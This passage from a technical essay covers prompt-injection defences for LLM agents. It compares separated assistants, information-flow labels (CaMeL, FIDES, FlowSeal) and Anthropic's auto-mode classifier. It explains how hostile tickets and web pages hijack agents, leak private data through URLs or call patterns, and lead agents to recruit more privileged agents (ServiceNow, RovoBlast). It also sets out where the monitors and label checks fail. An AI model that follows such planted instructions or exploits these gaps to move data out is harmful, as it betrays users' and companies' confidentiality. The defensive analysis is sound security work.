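A company can remove a property without removing a tool. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. The assistant satisfies the rule if a person confirms every booking and it visits only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. But the ZombieAgent and coffee shop website attacks got data out through addresses that the model had not altered. The address restriction therefore works only if attackers can't get their own pages into the trusted sources, which rules out using an ordinary search engine as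 one.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", because such an agent can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, not just private data. An agent without that access can write and communicate freely only in a sandbox or somewhere else where damage doesn't matter. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

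Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection to the rule, but the rule now depends heavily on what the company counts as sensitive. If the company fails to include its public help pages, an agent that reads tickets and edits those pages would pass the test, and an attacker could use a ticket to get a false refund address onto them. Combining untrusted input with private access can also cause harm. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer.

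### One question, four designs

Suppose Ben asks the assistant to "compare our refund policy with competitors' published policies". The company publicly offers refunds for 30 days. Its internal refund rules, which Ben is allowed to read, let staff extend this to 60 days for customers who threaten to leave, and the company doesn't want its eight competitors to know. Suppose also that nobody has limited the search to the refund rules, so `search_kb` returns a customer's ticket along with them. Both the ticket and one competitor's web page contain hostile text.

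| Design | What the hostile page can do | What the hostile ticket can do | What Ben loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate assistants | Falsify terms, and distort the comparison if Ben pastes its text across | Distort the comparison, or trick Ben into pasting private data into the web assistant | A comparison that runs without him |
| Web research first, then private reading | Distort the comparison | Distort the comparison | Web searches prompted by what the private documents say |
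| Web access ends at the first private read | Distort the comparison, or end web access early | Distort the comparison | The same searches, and any later web question in that conversation |
| Web reader that returns fixed fields | Falsify one competitor's fields | Distort the comparison, or send data out if the assistant can choose what the reader fetches | Anything that has no field |

In all four designs, whoever controls the hostile page can also learn what the web-reading model was given, including Ben's question. The table assumes that the display code removes images and links from answers, since either could carry private data out.

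### Two separate assistants

The company could run a private assistant with `search_kb` and a web assistant with `fetch_url`, and prevent either from calling the other. Ben would then ask the web assistant for the competitors' terms, paste its summary into the private assistant and ask that assistant for the comparison.

The hostile page can hijack the web assistant, which holds only what Ben typed. The hijacked assistant can report a competitor's 30 days as 14. If its summary contains hostile instructions, Ben will paste them into the private assistant, where they could affect its searches and its answer. They still can't make the private assistant send out the 60-day rule, because it makes no web requests.

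A hostile ticket could hijack the private assistant and make it tell Ben that it needs one more fact, then give him a search phrase to paste into the web assistant. If the phrase contains another customer's details, Ben will send them out when he pastes it. The company should therefore let text move from the web assistant to the private one, but not the other way. If Ben needs another search, he should write the question himself.

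### Web research first

Software can do Ben's copying for him if it fixes the order of the work:

1. The assistant starts with web tools and no private tools. Its context window contains Ben's question and the company's standing instructions.
2. It collects the eight policies. The software then removes the web tools for the rest of the conversation.
3. The software adds `search_kb`, and the assistant reads the internal rules and writes the comparison.

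In one of Meta's examples of a safe change within a session, an agent starts with internet access, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems with communication disabled. To steal data, an attack has to get hostile text to the agent, reach private data and then send that data out. In this design, the agent can no longer send data out once it can reach private data.

The hostile page's instructions stay in the context window during the private phase, so the comparison may be wrong. Those instructions can cause a data leak only during the web phase, so the company should not load the assistant's stored memory of Ben until that phase is over, and Ben shouldn't put anything secret in his question. The assistant reads the hostile ticket after the web tools are gone, so the ticket's instructions can't send data out through them.

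If the internal rules turn out to treat gift cards differently, the assistant can't go back to the web to see how competitors treat them, so Ben has to start a new conversation with a question in his own words. This is a small nuisance for a refund comparison. The same restriction would rule out Ana's investigation of the acquisition target, because each internal document might suggest another web search.

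### Web access that ends with the first private read

In a more flexible design, the assistant starts with both tools and loses `fetch_url` as soon as `search_kb` returns anything. The assistant can then answer questions that need only the web as usual, and nobody has to decide in advance which kind of question Ben is asking.

The software must withdraw web access before it passes the results of a private search to the model. Models can request several tools at once, so a web request and a private search may run at the same time. This is safe if the model wrote the web address before it saw any private text.

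Ben mentions "our refund policy" first, so the model may look that up first and lose web access before it has read any competitor's page. The description of `search_kb` should warn the model that calling it ends web access. This warning helps the model complete the task, but the protection doesn't depend on it. The hostile page could also leave the comparison incomplete by getting the model to call `search_kb` early.

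After the software withdraws `fetch_url`, it has to keep the tool unavailable for the rest of the conversation. If it restores the tool when Ben asks his next question, the 60-day rule is still in the context window, and the model can include it in the next web request.

### The Chinese Wall policy

Restrictions that depend on what someone has already read are older than language models. In 1989, Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised one that financial firms use for analysts who advise competing clients. They group files by company, and group companies that compete into a "conflict of interest class". A new analyst may open any file. Once she has read Oil Company A's files, she may still open Bank A's, but the software refuses Oil Company B's. She may read file f only if, for every file g she has already read,

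company(f) = company(g) or class(f) ≠ class(g)

The software therefore has to record who has read what.

This rule would be too strict if it treated the web and the company's documents as two rivals in the same class. After reading a competitor's page, the assistant could not open the company's own refund rules, so it could never compare the two in a single session. The assistant needs a wall that blocks access in only one direction.

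Brewer and Nash's rule about writing fits better. It forbids anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's undisguised information. Suppose one analyst can read Oil Company A's and Bank A's files, and another can read Oil Company B's and Bank A's. Without the rule, the first could copy Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, where the second could read a rival's secrets without opening a forbidden file. A web request is also a kind of write, because it sends the address to an outsider's server. The same principle therefore forbids web requests by an assistant that has read the refund rules.

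They also insist that the policy apply to the person, not to each program she runs, since otherwise she could open the two oil companies' files in different programs. Designers of assistants can easily make the mistake of restricting each program separately. Suppose Ben's assistant has lost web access but can start a helper that has an empty context window and `fetch_url`. If the assistant writes the helper's instructions, it can include the 60-day rule, so the helper must inherit the restriction. The software should attach the restriction to the conversation and everything started from it, but not to Ben himself, because he would then lose web access after opening one ticket.

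### A web reader that returns fixed fields

In the fourth design, a separate model reads the web and has no access to private documents. For each competitor, it returns a record like this:

```
{
  "window_days":     30,
  "restocking_fee":  0,
  "return_postage":  "customer",
  "refund_method":   "original payment"
}
```

Ordinary code accepts only a whole number of days from 0 to 365, a whole percentage from 0 to 100, and one of four listed values for each of the other fields. The code adds the competitor's name itself. The main assistant, which can read the internal rules but not the web, receives the eight records and writes the comparison.

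The hostile page can still make the reader report a 365-day refund period, and Ben might then recommend a needlessly generous policy. But the page can't give instructions to the main assistant. If the company starts a fresh reader for each competitor, the page can't alter the other seven competitors' records either.

The hostile ticket can still hijack the main assistant, so the company has to control what that assistant sends to the web reader. If the assistant can write the reader's instructions, it can tell the reader to fetch an address that contains the 60-day rule. Letting the assistant choose only among the eight competitors would be much better, though a competitor could still learn something from whether and when the reader visits. The safest arrangement is for ordinary code to run the reader on all eight sites every night, whatever Ben asks.

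### Why a sentence can carry an instruction

Developers sometimes have a second model read web pages and return a summary to the main assistant. This doesn't reliably filter out attacks, because a hostile page can hijack the second model and control what it writes. The summary can then include a request addressed to the main assistant, which may be more likely to follow it because it comes from one of the company's own programs.

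A record with the four fields above can take

366 × 101 × 4 × 4 = 591,456

different values, or about 19 bits. An 800-token summary has roughly 3,200 characters. If each could be any letter or a space, the summary could carry up to 3,200 × log₂ 27, or about 15,200 bits. Real English carries far less, but still enough for detailed instructions. The format matters as much as the amount, because the number 30 in a field for days doesn't tell the model to do anything.

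A single free-text field, such as "notes", would undo this protection. A field with a length limit is safer than free text but less safe than a choice from a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest that a programming agent could see outside code only as a strictly formatted description, with method names of up to 30 characters. They think planted instructions would be unlikely to survive this. Thirty characters can still hold a short command, so a fixed list is the better option where the task permits one.

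Fixed fields are much less effective at preventing secrets from leaking. In Ben's case, the secret is the number 60, which would fit in `window_days`. Fixed fields should therefore carry information only from the web side to the private side.

### Quarantined models and other patterns

The web reader is a variation on the dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison. In that pattern, a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, while a privileged model plans the work and uses the tools without ever seeing that text. In Ben's case, ordinary code would fetch each page and pass it to the quarantined model, so even a hijacked reader couldn't request another address.

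The quarantined model can also return free text that the privileged model never reads. Suppose Ben wants each competitor's exact wording on sale items. The quarantined model copies out the passage, and ordinary code stores it under a name such as `$SALE_3`. The privileged model writes an answer containing that name, and the code substitutes the passage only when it displays the answer to Ben. Hostile text in the passage can't instruct the privileged model, though it can still mislead Ben. The privileged model also can't compare the passages, because it hasn't read them.

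A quarantined model can still leak any private data in its context window. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts replies. If that model sees both an attacker's email and the user's private messages, it can hide private data in the draft, which the privileged model sends without reading. The company should therefore never give a quarantined model both the hostile ticket and the refund rules if its output will leave the company.

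The paper describes six patterns that share one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, the design must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What the software enforces | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from prepared actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results; in the user's message, it can cause a wrong choice |
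| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Falsify the value for its own document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the text, and the privileged model handles the result unseen | Falsify that result |
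| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Running one reader for each competitor is an example of map-reduce. In the paper's example, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be sent to accounts, but it can't redirect the email or cause other files to be sent.

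Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications by reasoning about each design, without measuring attack rates. Their analysis shows what a fixed list of values can express, but not how often a quarantined model fills in the right value, which a company would have to test on real pages. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific applications. A refund-comparison tool fits that advice much better than an assistant that does whatever Ana asks.

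### RovoBlast

Many products already have separate components for internal search and the web. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, searches Jira, Confluence and other connected services, and its ResearchAgent browses the open web. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how an attacker could use both in a single run.

Rovo accepted links that filled in the user's chat message. When a logged-in employee clicked an attacker's link, Rovo treated the text in it as the employee's own request. Rovo could then search internal content with the employee's access rights and pass the results to ResearchAgent, which could send them to an outside website. Varonis reports that the attack usually needed no second request and little effort to get around safeguards, and that nothing warned the employee that a link had supplied the message.

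Varonis learned of some of these capabilities by asking Rovo to list its data sources and tools. This is weak evidence by itself because a model's description of itself can be wrong. Atlassian's response is better evidence, although its summary in loacker's Bugcrowd entry, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, describes the problem only as an information disclosure vulnerability in Rovo. The entry records a $6,000 reward and a completed fix, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to 8 July.

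RovoBlast would defeat some defences that rely on the user's request. In the plan-then-execute pattern, for example, the model would have based its plan on the attacker's message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't protect against hostile text in the user's prompt. A rule that web research must always come before private reading would have prevented this theft, whoever wrote the prompt, because no web request could have followed a private read.

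The published accounts describe a fix to the link but no separation between internal search and ResearchAgent. Varonis still advises customers to disable browsing agents they don't need and to keep legal, personnel and finance systems out of Rovo's reach. It also warns that blocking one way for data to leave doesn't remove the risk. The Hacker News reports a separate attack by PromptArmor that still worked with Rovo's web-search option switched off. PromptArmor is the only source for this finding, and it is unclear whether Atlassian has since fixed the problem. A company that relies on such a switch should test whether data can still leave when it is off.

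### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

In the ServiceNow test, the agents had different jobs and tools, but according to AppOmni, three default settings let them work together. The underlying model supported "agent discovery", the platform grouped agents deployed in the same place into one team, and each agent was discoverable by the others. If an agent couldn't finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for one that could.

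Aaron Costello tested two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents with the company's protection against prompt injection switched on throughout. One agent read support tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and planted instructions in that user's ticket. When an administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, the second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

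TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. According to AppOmni, though, agents run by default with the rights of the user who starts the interaction. That user was an administrator, so both agents had administrator rights and differed only in their tools. The first agent could use the second's tools by sending it a request.

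This attack didn't need web access, because the attacker could read the ticket that the second agent changed. Removing only `fetch_url` from a similar system would not have prevented the theft. The attack supports Meta's decision to include state changes in the Rule of Two. In other tests, text that Costello planted got agents to email records and give an attacker's account the administrator role.

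ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and he largely agreed. In The Hacker News (2025), he said the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow is right that each component worked as configured and that customers can change the settings. But AppOmni notes that the platform often groups agents without users realising it. Customers who assumed that separate agents were isolated had to discover and correct the problem themselves.

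AppOmni recommends giving each task a separate team of only the agents it needs, and having a person supervise tools that change records or send email. Separate teams limit a hijacked agent to its own team's tools, though they don't prevent the hijacking. AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents for unusual behaviour, and sells a product that does so.

The categorising agent could have been isolated much more strictly. If the company uses 12 ticket categories, the agent's answer needs only log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Ordinary code could accept one of the 12 names, write it to the ticket and reject everything else. The hostile ticket could still have been miscategorised, but its text could not have reached the agent that edits records through the categorising agent's answer.

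## Can labels on data replace strict separation?

Designs that keep private reading apart from the web restrict a whole session. Once `search_kb` returns anything, the assistant loses `fetch_url`, even if the search found only the holiday calendar. Information-flow control is more selective because the software labels each piece of data, works out the label of anything made from it, and checks that label before the data goes anywhere. The assistant could then fetch the rival's accounts for Ana after finding the acquisition memo, as long as nothing from the memo goes into the address.

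### Readers and trust

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning gave the method its mathematical form. Her model assigns every file or variable to a security class. An operation gives the class of data combined from two sources, and a relation defines when data may flow from one class to another. The classes form a lattice, so any two have a single least restrictive class that respects the limits of both. Software can therefore compute one label for a summary of any number of documents.

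Labels on an assistant's data need to record who may read the data and how far its source is trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines labels so that only people who may read every source may read the result, and the result is trusted only if every source is. The company should limit the readers of its Sunday briefing in the same way.

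Suppose only Ana and the finance chief may read the memo. All staff may read the customer's ticket, but an outsider wrote it.

| Data | Readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition memo | Ana, finance chief | Trusted |
| Customer's ticket | All staff | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Ana, finance chief | Untrusted |

The summary is as private as the memo and as doubtful as the ticket.

### Two checks before each action

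Costa and colleagues describe two checks. The reader check lets data out only if everyone who would receive it is among its permitted readers. The trust check lets a consequential tool call go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Applied to the summary, they give these results:

| Action | Who receives the summary | Reader check | Trust check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it to Ana | Ana | Passes | Not needed |
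| Post it in a channel with Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben | Fails | Fails |
| Put it in a web address | The server's owner | Fails | Fails |

The software shows Ana the summary and refuses the other two actions. The trust check doesn't apply to showing her the summary because Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless.

The second row applies to answers that several people read. Under the rule from Bhatt and colleagues, the assistant may retrieve only what every member of the channel can open. With labels, it can read the memo and, when the check blocks it from posting the answer in the channel, send the answer to Ana privately.

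Using only one of the checks leaves a gap. With only the reader check, the hostile ticket could not make the assistant send the price to anyone who isn't permitted to read it, but it could make the assistant email a false summary to the finance chief, who is a permitted reader. With only the trust check, an assistant that had read the memo and nothing untrusted could send the price to anyone. Ana sometimes wants the assistant to send the price outside the company, for example to its outside lawyers. No outsider's text influenced that request, so the software can treat it as her decision.

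*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a tool send data out if the call passes either check. That rule would be too loose for `fetch_url`, because the model could put the price in a web address by mistake. The company should require the reader check for every web request.

Treating answers as harmless can also let data leak. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in the answer, and a check that runs only before tool calls would have missed it. Costa and colleagues point out that the software can check answers too.

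### CaMeL: a program written in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It adds labels to the dual LLM pattern. The system calls its labels capabilities, although they are tags on data and not tickets of the kind Hardy proposed. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works. Suppose Ana asks for a comparison of the offer with the rival's accounts and gives their address:

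1. A planning model reads only Ana's question and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every result with its sources and its permitted readers.
3. Where the program has to make sense of a text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer with tags of its own.
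4. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The program might be:

```
docs     = search_kb("acquisition offer, shared customer")
accounts = fetch_url("reports.example/accounts?year=2025")
answer   = quarantined_model("Compare the offer with the accounts",
                             docs, accounts)
show(ana, answer)
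```

The hostile ticket is in `docs`, so it can hijack the quarantined model and distort the comparison. It can't change the address, which the planning model wrote before anyone opened the ticket. If the program had put `answer` into a web address, the policy would have blocked the call because of the limits on who may read the memo.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms the value of the tags with computer-checked proofs. In its example, an assistant with access to private notes answers an email. Without tags, the hijacked quarantined model quotes the notes in its reply, and the program sends it. With tags, the interpreter blocks every reply, even a legitimate one that uses nothing from the notes, because it treats the model's answer as private if any of the model's inputs was private.

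Like any plan fixed in advance, the program can't follow up a lead that it finds in a ticket.

### FIDES: hiding what would restrict the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one tool call at a time. Its planner requests tools in the ordinary way, and the code that runs the calls checks each one first. This differs from the description by Christodorescu and colleagues, who group FIDES with CaMeL as a system that writes code to solve the task.

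The planner's context window has its own label, which starts as trusted and public. When `search_kb` returns the memo and the ticket, the software compares their labels with the context's. Fewer people may read the memo, and the ticket is less trusted, so the software stores both texts in variables and shows the planner only names such as `#search_kb_0`. The planner then requests the rival's accounts. Its context still contains nothing private or untrusted, so the request passes both checks, whereas a session-wide rule would have refused it.

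The accounts come from outside the company, so the software hides them too. The planner calls a quarantined model to compare the three hidden texts and receives the name of a fourth variable, which holds the result. That variable's label lists Ana and the finance chief as readers and marks the text as untrusted. As in the dual LLM pattern, the planner's answer contains only the variable's name, and Ana sees the text.

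If the planner needs the contents of a variable, it can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label and many later calls will fail the checks. Or it can query the quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES records the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from an untrusted email while refusing free text from the same email. In one example, the planner receives only confirmation that an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model then extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without opening it.

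FIDES normally labels the user's message as trusted and public. If Ana types that the company offered 412 million, the planner can put that number in a web address and the request will pass both checks. The company could label her messages as readable only by her, but the reader check would then block every web request from the start.

### What the tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never once the software checked labels. The hiding alone was not enough. With the checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could still open a hostile variable and carry on. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

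| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables lets the agent complete many of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block, except in travel, where few tasks broke a rule and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file and the checks exist to stop an agent from acting on text it can't trust.

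The zero was measured with labels that were guaranteed to be correct. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but a company can't assume that its own documents are labeled correctly. In this evaluation, FIDES also hid text only when it was untrusted and left private data to the reader check, so the test provides little evidence about hiding a memo.

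Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo, but they object to the comparison behind it. In practice, an undefended agent asks a person before each consequential action, and benchmarks don't count those interruptions. They counted them, using o3-mini and assuming that the person approves every legitimate request:

| Agent | Approvals needed over the benchmark | Tasks completed with no approval |
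|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The paper's own system, Prudentia, extends FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and rules that apply, and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. By this measure, labels save work because a person has to decide only when a call fails a check. That is a real benefit for agents that would otherwise ask for approval each time, but it matters less for `fetch_url`, which many products let the model use without approval.

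Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so their completion rates are out of date. The refusals depend much less on the model, since they come from ordinary code.

### Leaks without planted instructions

An outsider can also get private data by asking for it in a way that the model doesn't recognise as a request. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested an assistant that held one person's sensitive records and dealt with other people on that person's behalf. They designed three approaches:

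- The outsider shares a page for joint work and leaves a section for the assistant to fill in.
- The outsider lists true and false claims about the person and asks the assistant to delete the errors. The claims that remain are the true ones.
- The outsider asks for a one-word reply by email, while a shared page asks for the details.

The main defence used for comparison was a prompt from earlier research that told the model to check identity and consent in a fixed order. It had limited the attacks it was developed for to exposing at most 3 percent of the sensitive items. The new attacks got past it because the model never treated them as requests for information.

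Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, makes the decision outside the conversation. The company first registers each sensitive record, its owner and the people who may receive it. Ordinary code tracks which records the assistant reads and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If the recipient is neither approved nor blocked, the code gives a separate model the protected records and the proposed text, and that model answers only "safe" or "blocked". The assistant ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

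| Approach | Sensitive items leaked, prompt only | Sensitive items leaked, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page to fill in | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| List to correct | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request split between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The text of the paper gives 38.5 percent for the last prompt-only figure, where its table has 43.8. The gap is large either way.

FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7 percent for the prompt. A run cost 10.9 cents, up from 9.2 with no defence, and took 37 percent longer, mainly because the assistant kept rewriting messages that the code had blocked. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leaks from the list to be corrected fell to zero, from 34.7 percent under another defence. But that test counted only facts copied word for word, and Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as the checker's main weakness.

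They leave prompt injection out of scope, so the results don't show what would happen with the hostile ticket. A hijacked assistant could try to mislead the checker, since it writes the text the checker reads. They also did not test FIDES. They describe it as leaving enforcement to the model, but according to Costa and colleagues, its checks are ordinary code.

### Labels that spread to everything

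Labels only become stricter as data is combined, which caused trouble long before language models existed. Under a rule from 1969, when a user opened a file, the system relabelled it to match the most secret file the user had open. For example, if someone looked up a word while writing a secret report, the dictionary became secret too.

Assistants have the same problem because nobody can tell which parts of a context window influenced a given sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of it did. If one of 20 chunks comes from the memo, even an answer about parking permits becomes readable only by Ana and the finance chief. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that labels can grow until they cover everything and no longer distinguish anything. In one extreme case, Shim and colleagues replaced FlowSeal's separate model with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, and the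 assistant completed none of its harmless tasks.

Labelling tools instead of data would not help. SEAgent, the framework by Ji and colleagues, gives each tool fixed labels, so everything from `search_kb` would count as equally private.

Researchers have tried to work out which inputs influenced a tool call and to drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) reports removing more of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo than any of seven other methods, the closest of which removed 38.3 percent. No attack got past the trust check in that test, but the method kept the labels of only "almost all" the inputs that attacks had used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. Both approaches give up some certainty, because an estimate can be wrong about an input that matters.

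Hiding data in variables keeps the certainty but adds model calls. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* judges this overhead too high for assistants that must respond quickly.

### Wrong labels at the source

A reader label repeats any mistake in the access list it comes from. The salary spreadsheet that the whole company can open would carry the label "all staff", and every check would let Ben see it. Labels will also be wrong if the rights copied to chunks are out of date.

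Some data has no access list. For an email, Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, which leaves out anyone else it may have been shared with. Permitting too many readers is more dangerous. If Ana forwards a message from the outside lawyers to a colleague in support, that colleague becomes a permitted reader of the new email, whatever restriction the original had.

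Trust labels are harder still to get right because people copy text between documents. Ben might copy a customer's complaint containing hostile instructions into an internal report. If the company trusts everything in its reports folder, the trust check will let those instructions through. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted after a detector finds no prompt injection in it, but they warn against relying too much on such detectors. If an attacker fooled the detector once, the system would keep trusting that document.

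The AgentDojo tests include an example of a doubtful label. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious bank transaction. The transaction's description was hidden because it was untrusted, so the agent judged by the amount, which was labeled trusted, and the checks allowed it to change the password. But the sender of a payment chooses the amount, so on a real account an outsider could use it to influence the agent's decision.

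### What the choice of action reveals

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to visit the customer's website only if his ticket mentions a lawsuit. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question along with everything the search returned, including the memo. The hostile ticket can make that model return yes if the offer is above 400 million. If the company's policy exempts yes-or-no answers from the reader check, the assistant then requests a web address that contains nothing private, and the customer learns one bit from whether the visit arrives. Repeated questions could reveal the whole price. The planner should have sent the model only the ticket.

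FIDES does not claim to prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from which calls the assistant makes. A stronger property, noninterference, requires that everything an outsider can observe stays the same whatever the private data contains. They rejected it because enforcing it would amount to forbidding every outward call after any private read, which is the session-wide separation that labels were meant to replace.

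CaMeL has a related gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, accepts a criticism that its interpreter misses some dependencies in code such as this:

```
large = False
if offer > 400:
    large = True
```

If the offer is 350, the last line never runs, so `large` keeps its initial label even though its value now reveals that the offer is at most 400. The criticism concerned trust labels, but the interpreter could lose a reader restriction in the same way. The gap can be closed in principle, since *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents with labels like CaMeL's and proves noninterference for it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* leaves repairing the interpreter to future work.

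Refusals can leak private data as well. CaMeL retries a program after a failure, and whether a call fails can depend on private data, so an observer may learn about that data from repeated attempts. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that an attacker who sees a refused request with its arguments can learn about the private notes, whereas seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. A company that sends its error logs to an outside vendor should therefore remove the arguments first, or the vendor will receive the blocked web address with the price in it.

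### Who may release data

Labels that could never be relaxed would stop much legitimate work, so every practical system allows exceptions. Declassification is a deliberate decision to release data to readers its label excludes. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Each exception makes the guarantee depend on somebody's judgement.

In FlowSeal, a model makes that judgement. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless this model wrongly answers "safe", so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. When they replaced the model with a rule that released everything, the leak rate for the shared page rose from 0.5 to 24.9 percent. FlowSeal can also share too little. In a test where the person would have consented to sharing, the assistant delivered only 32.7 percent of the records, compared with 61.0 to 85.6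 percent under the other defences, largely because it asked for consent less often.

In Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues have the user approve individual tool calls. They decided against letting users declassify data in general, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. If Ana declassified the offer price so that the assistant could send it to the lawyers, the assistant could then also put it in a web address. With Prudentia, she approves only the call that sends the price to the lawyers.

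It does let users endorse data. Their example is an email with a list of ten tasks. Endorsing the email reduces the number of approvals the assistant needs after reading it from ten to one. Fewer prompts matter because people who see many of them start to approve them without thinking. But if an outsider has added an eleventh task in text that Ana doesn't notice, her one click also makes that instruction trusted, and the software will no longer stop the assistant from carrying it out.

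## Do approval prompts and more resistant models make these limits unnecessary?

Domain lists, separate sessions and labels all block some legitimate work. A company could do without them if something else reliably judged each action before the assistant took it. Ana could do this herself by answering a prompt before every web request, or a model trained to recognise attacks could do it for her. In 2026 Anthropic published extensive evidence that such a model judges actions better than a person does.

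### Anthropic's case for auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, the default on several paid plans since August 2026, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) approves or blocks these actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. The first scans whatever the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. The second is the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it isn't directly exposed to hostile text in a document or to a hijacked agent's arguments for an action.

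That post and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) report these tests:

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | A research vendor hired by Anthropic | Testers refused 13.6%; auto mode blocked 89% |
| 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten attempts each | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on |
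| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Auto mode missed 12%, then 7% after changes |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Anthropic | An earlier version missed 5.7% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | The earlier version missed 17% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees | Anthropic | The earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% |

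The testers worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it. Auto mode blocked the command in 937 cases and let it through in 116, and testers refused it in only six of those 116. Requiring both approvals would therefore have let through 10.4 percent of the commands, compared with 11.0 percent for auto mode alone.

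This is a serious case against strict limits. The person added almost nothing to what the classifier did, and the classifier rarely interrupted ordinary work. By contrast, FIDES failed to complete many harmless tasks when its label checks were on.

The 720 failed attacks are weaker evidence for auto mode than they appear. Without auto mode or any other safeguard, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the models alone resisted nearly all of them. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the newer models or auto mode. The attacks covered only 72 different scenarios. If 4 percent of all such scenarios were breakable, a sample of 72 would still include no breakable ones about 5 percent of the time.

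### From code to company documents

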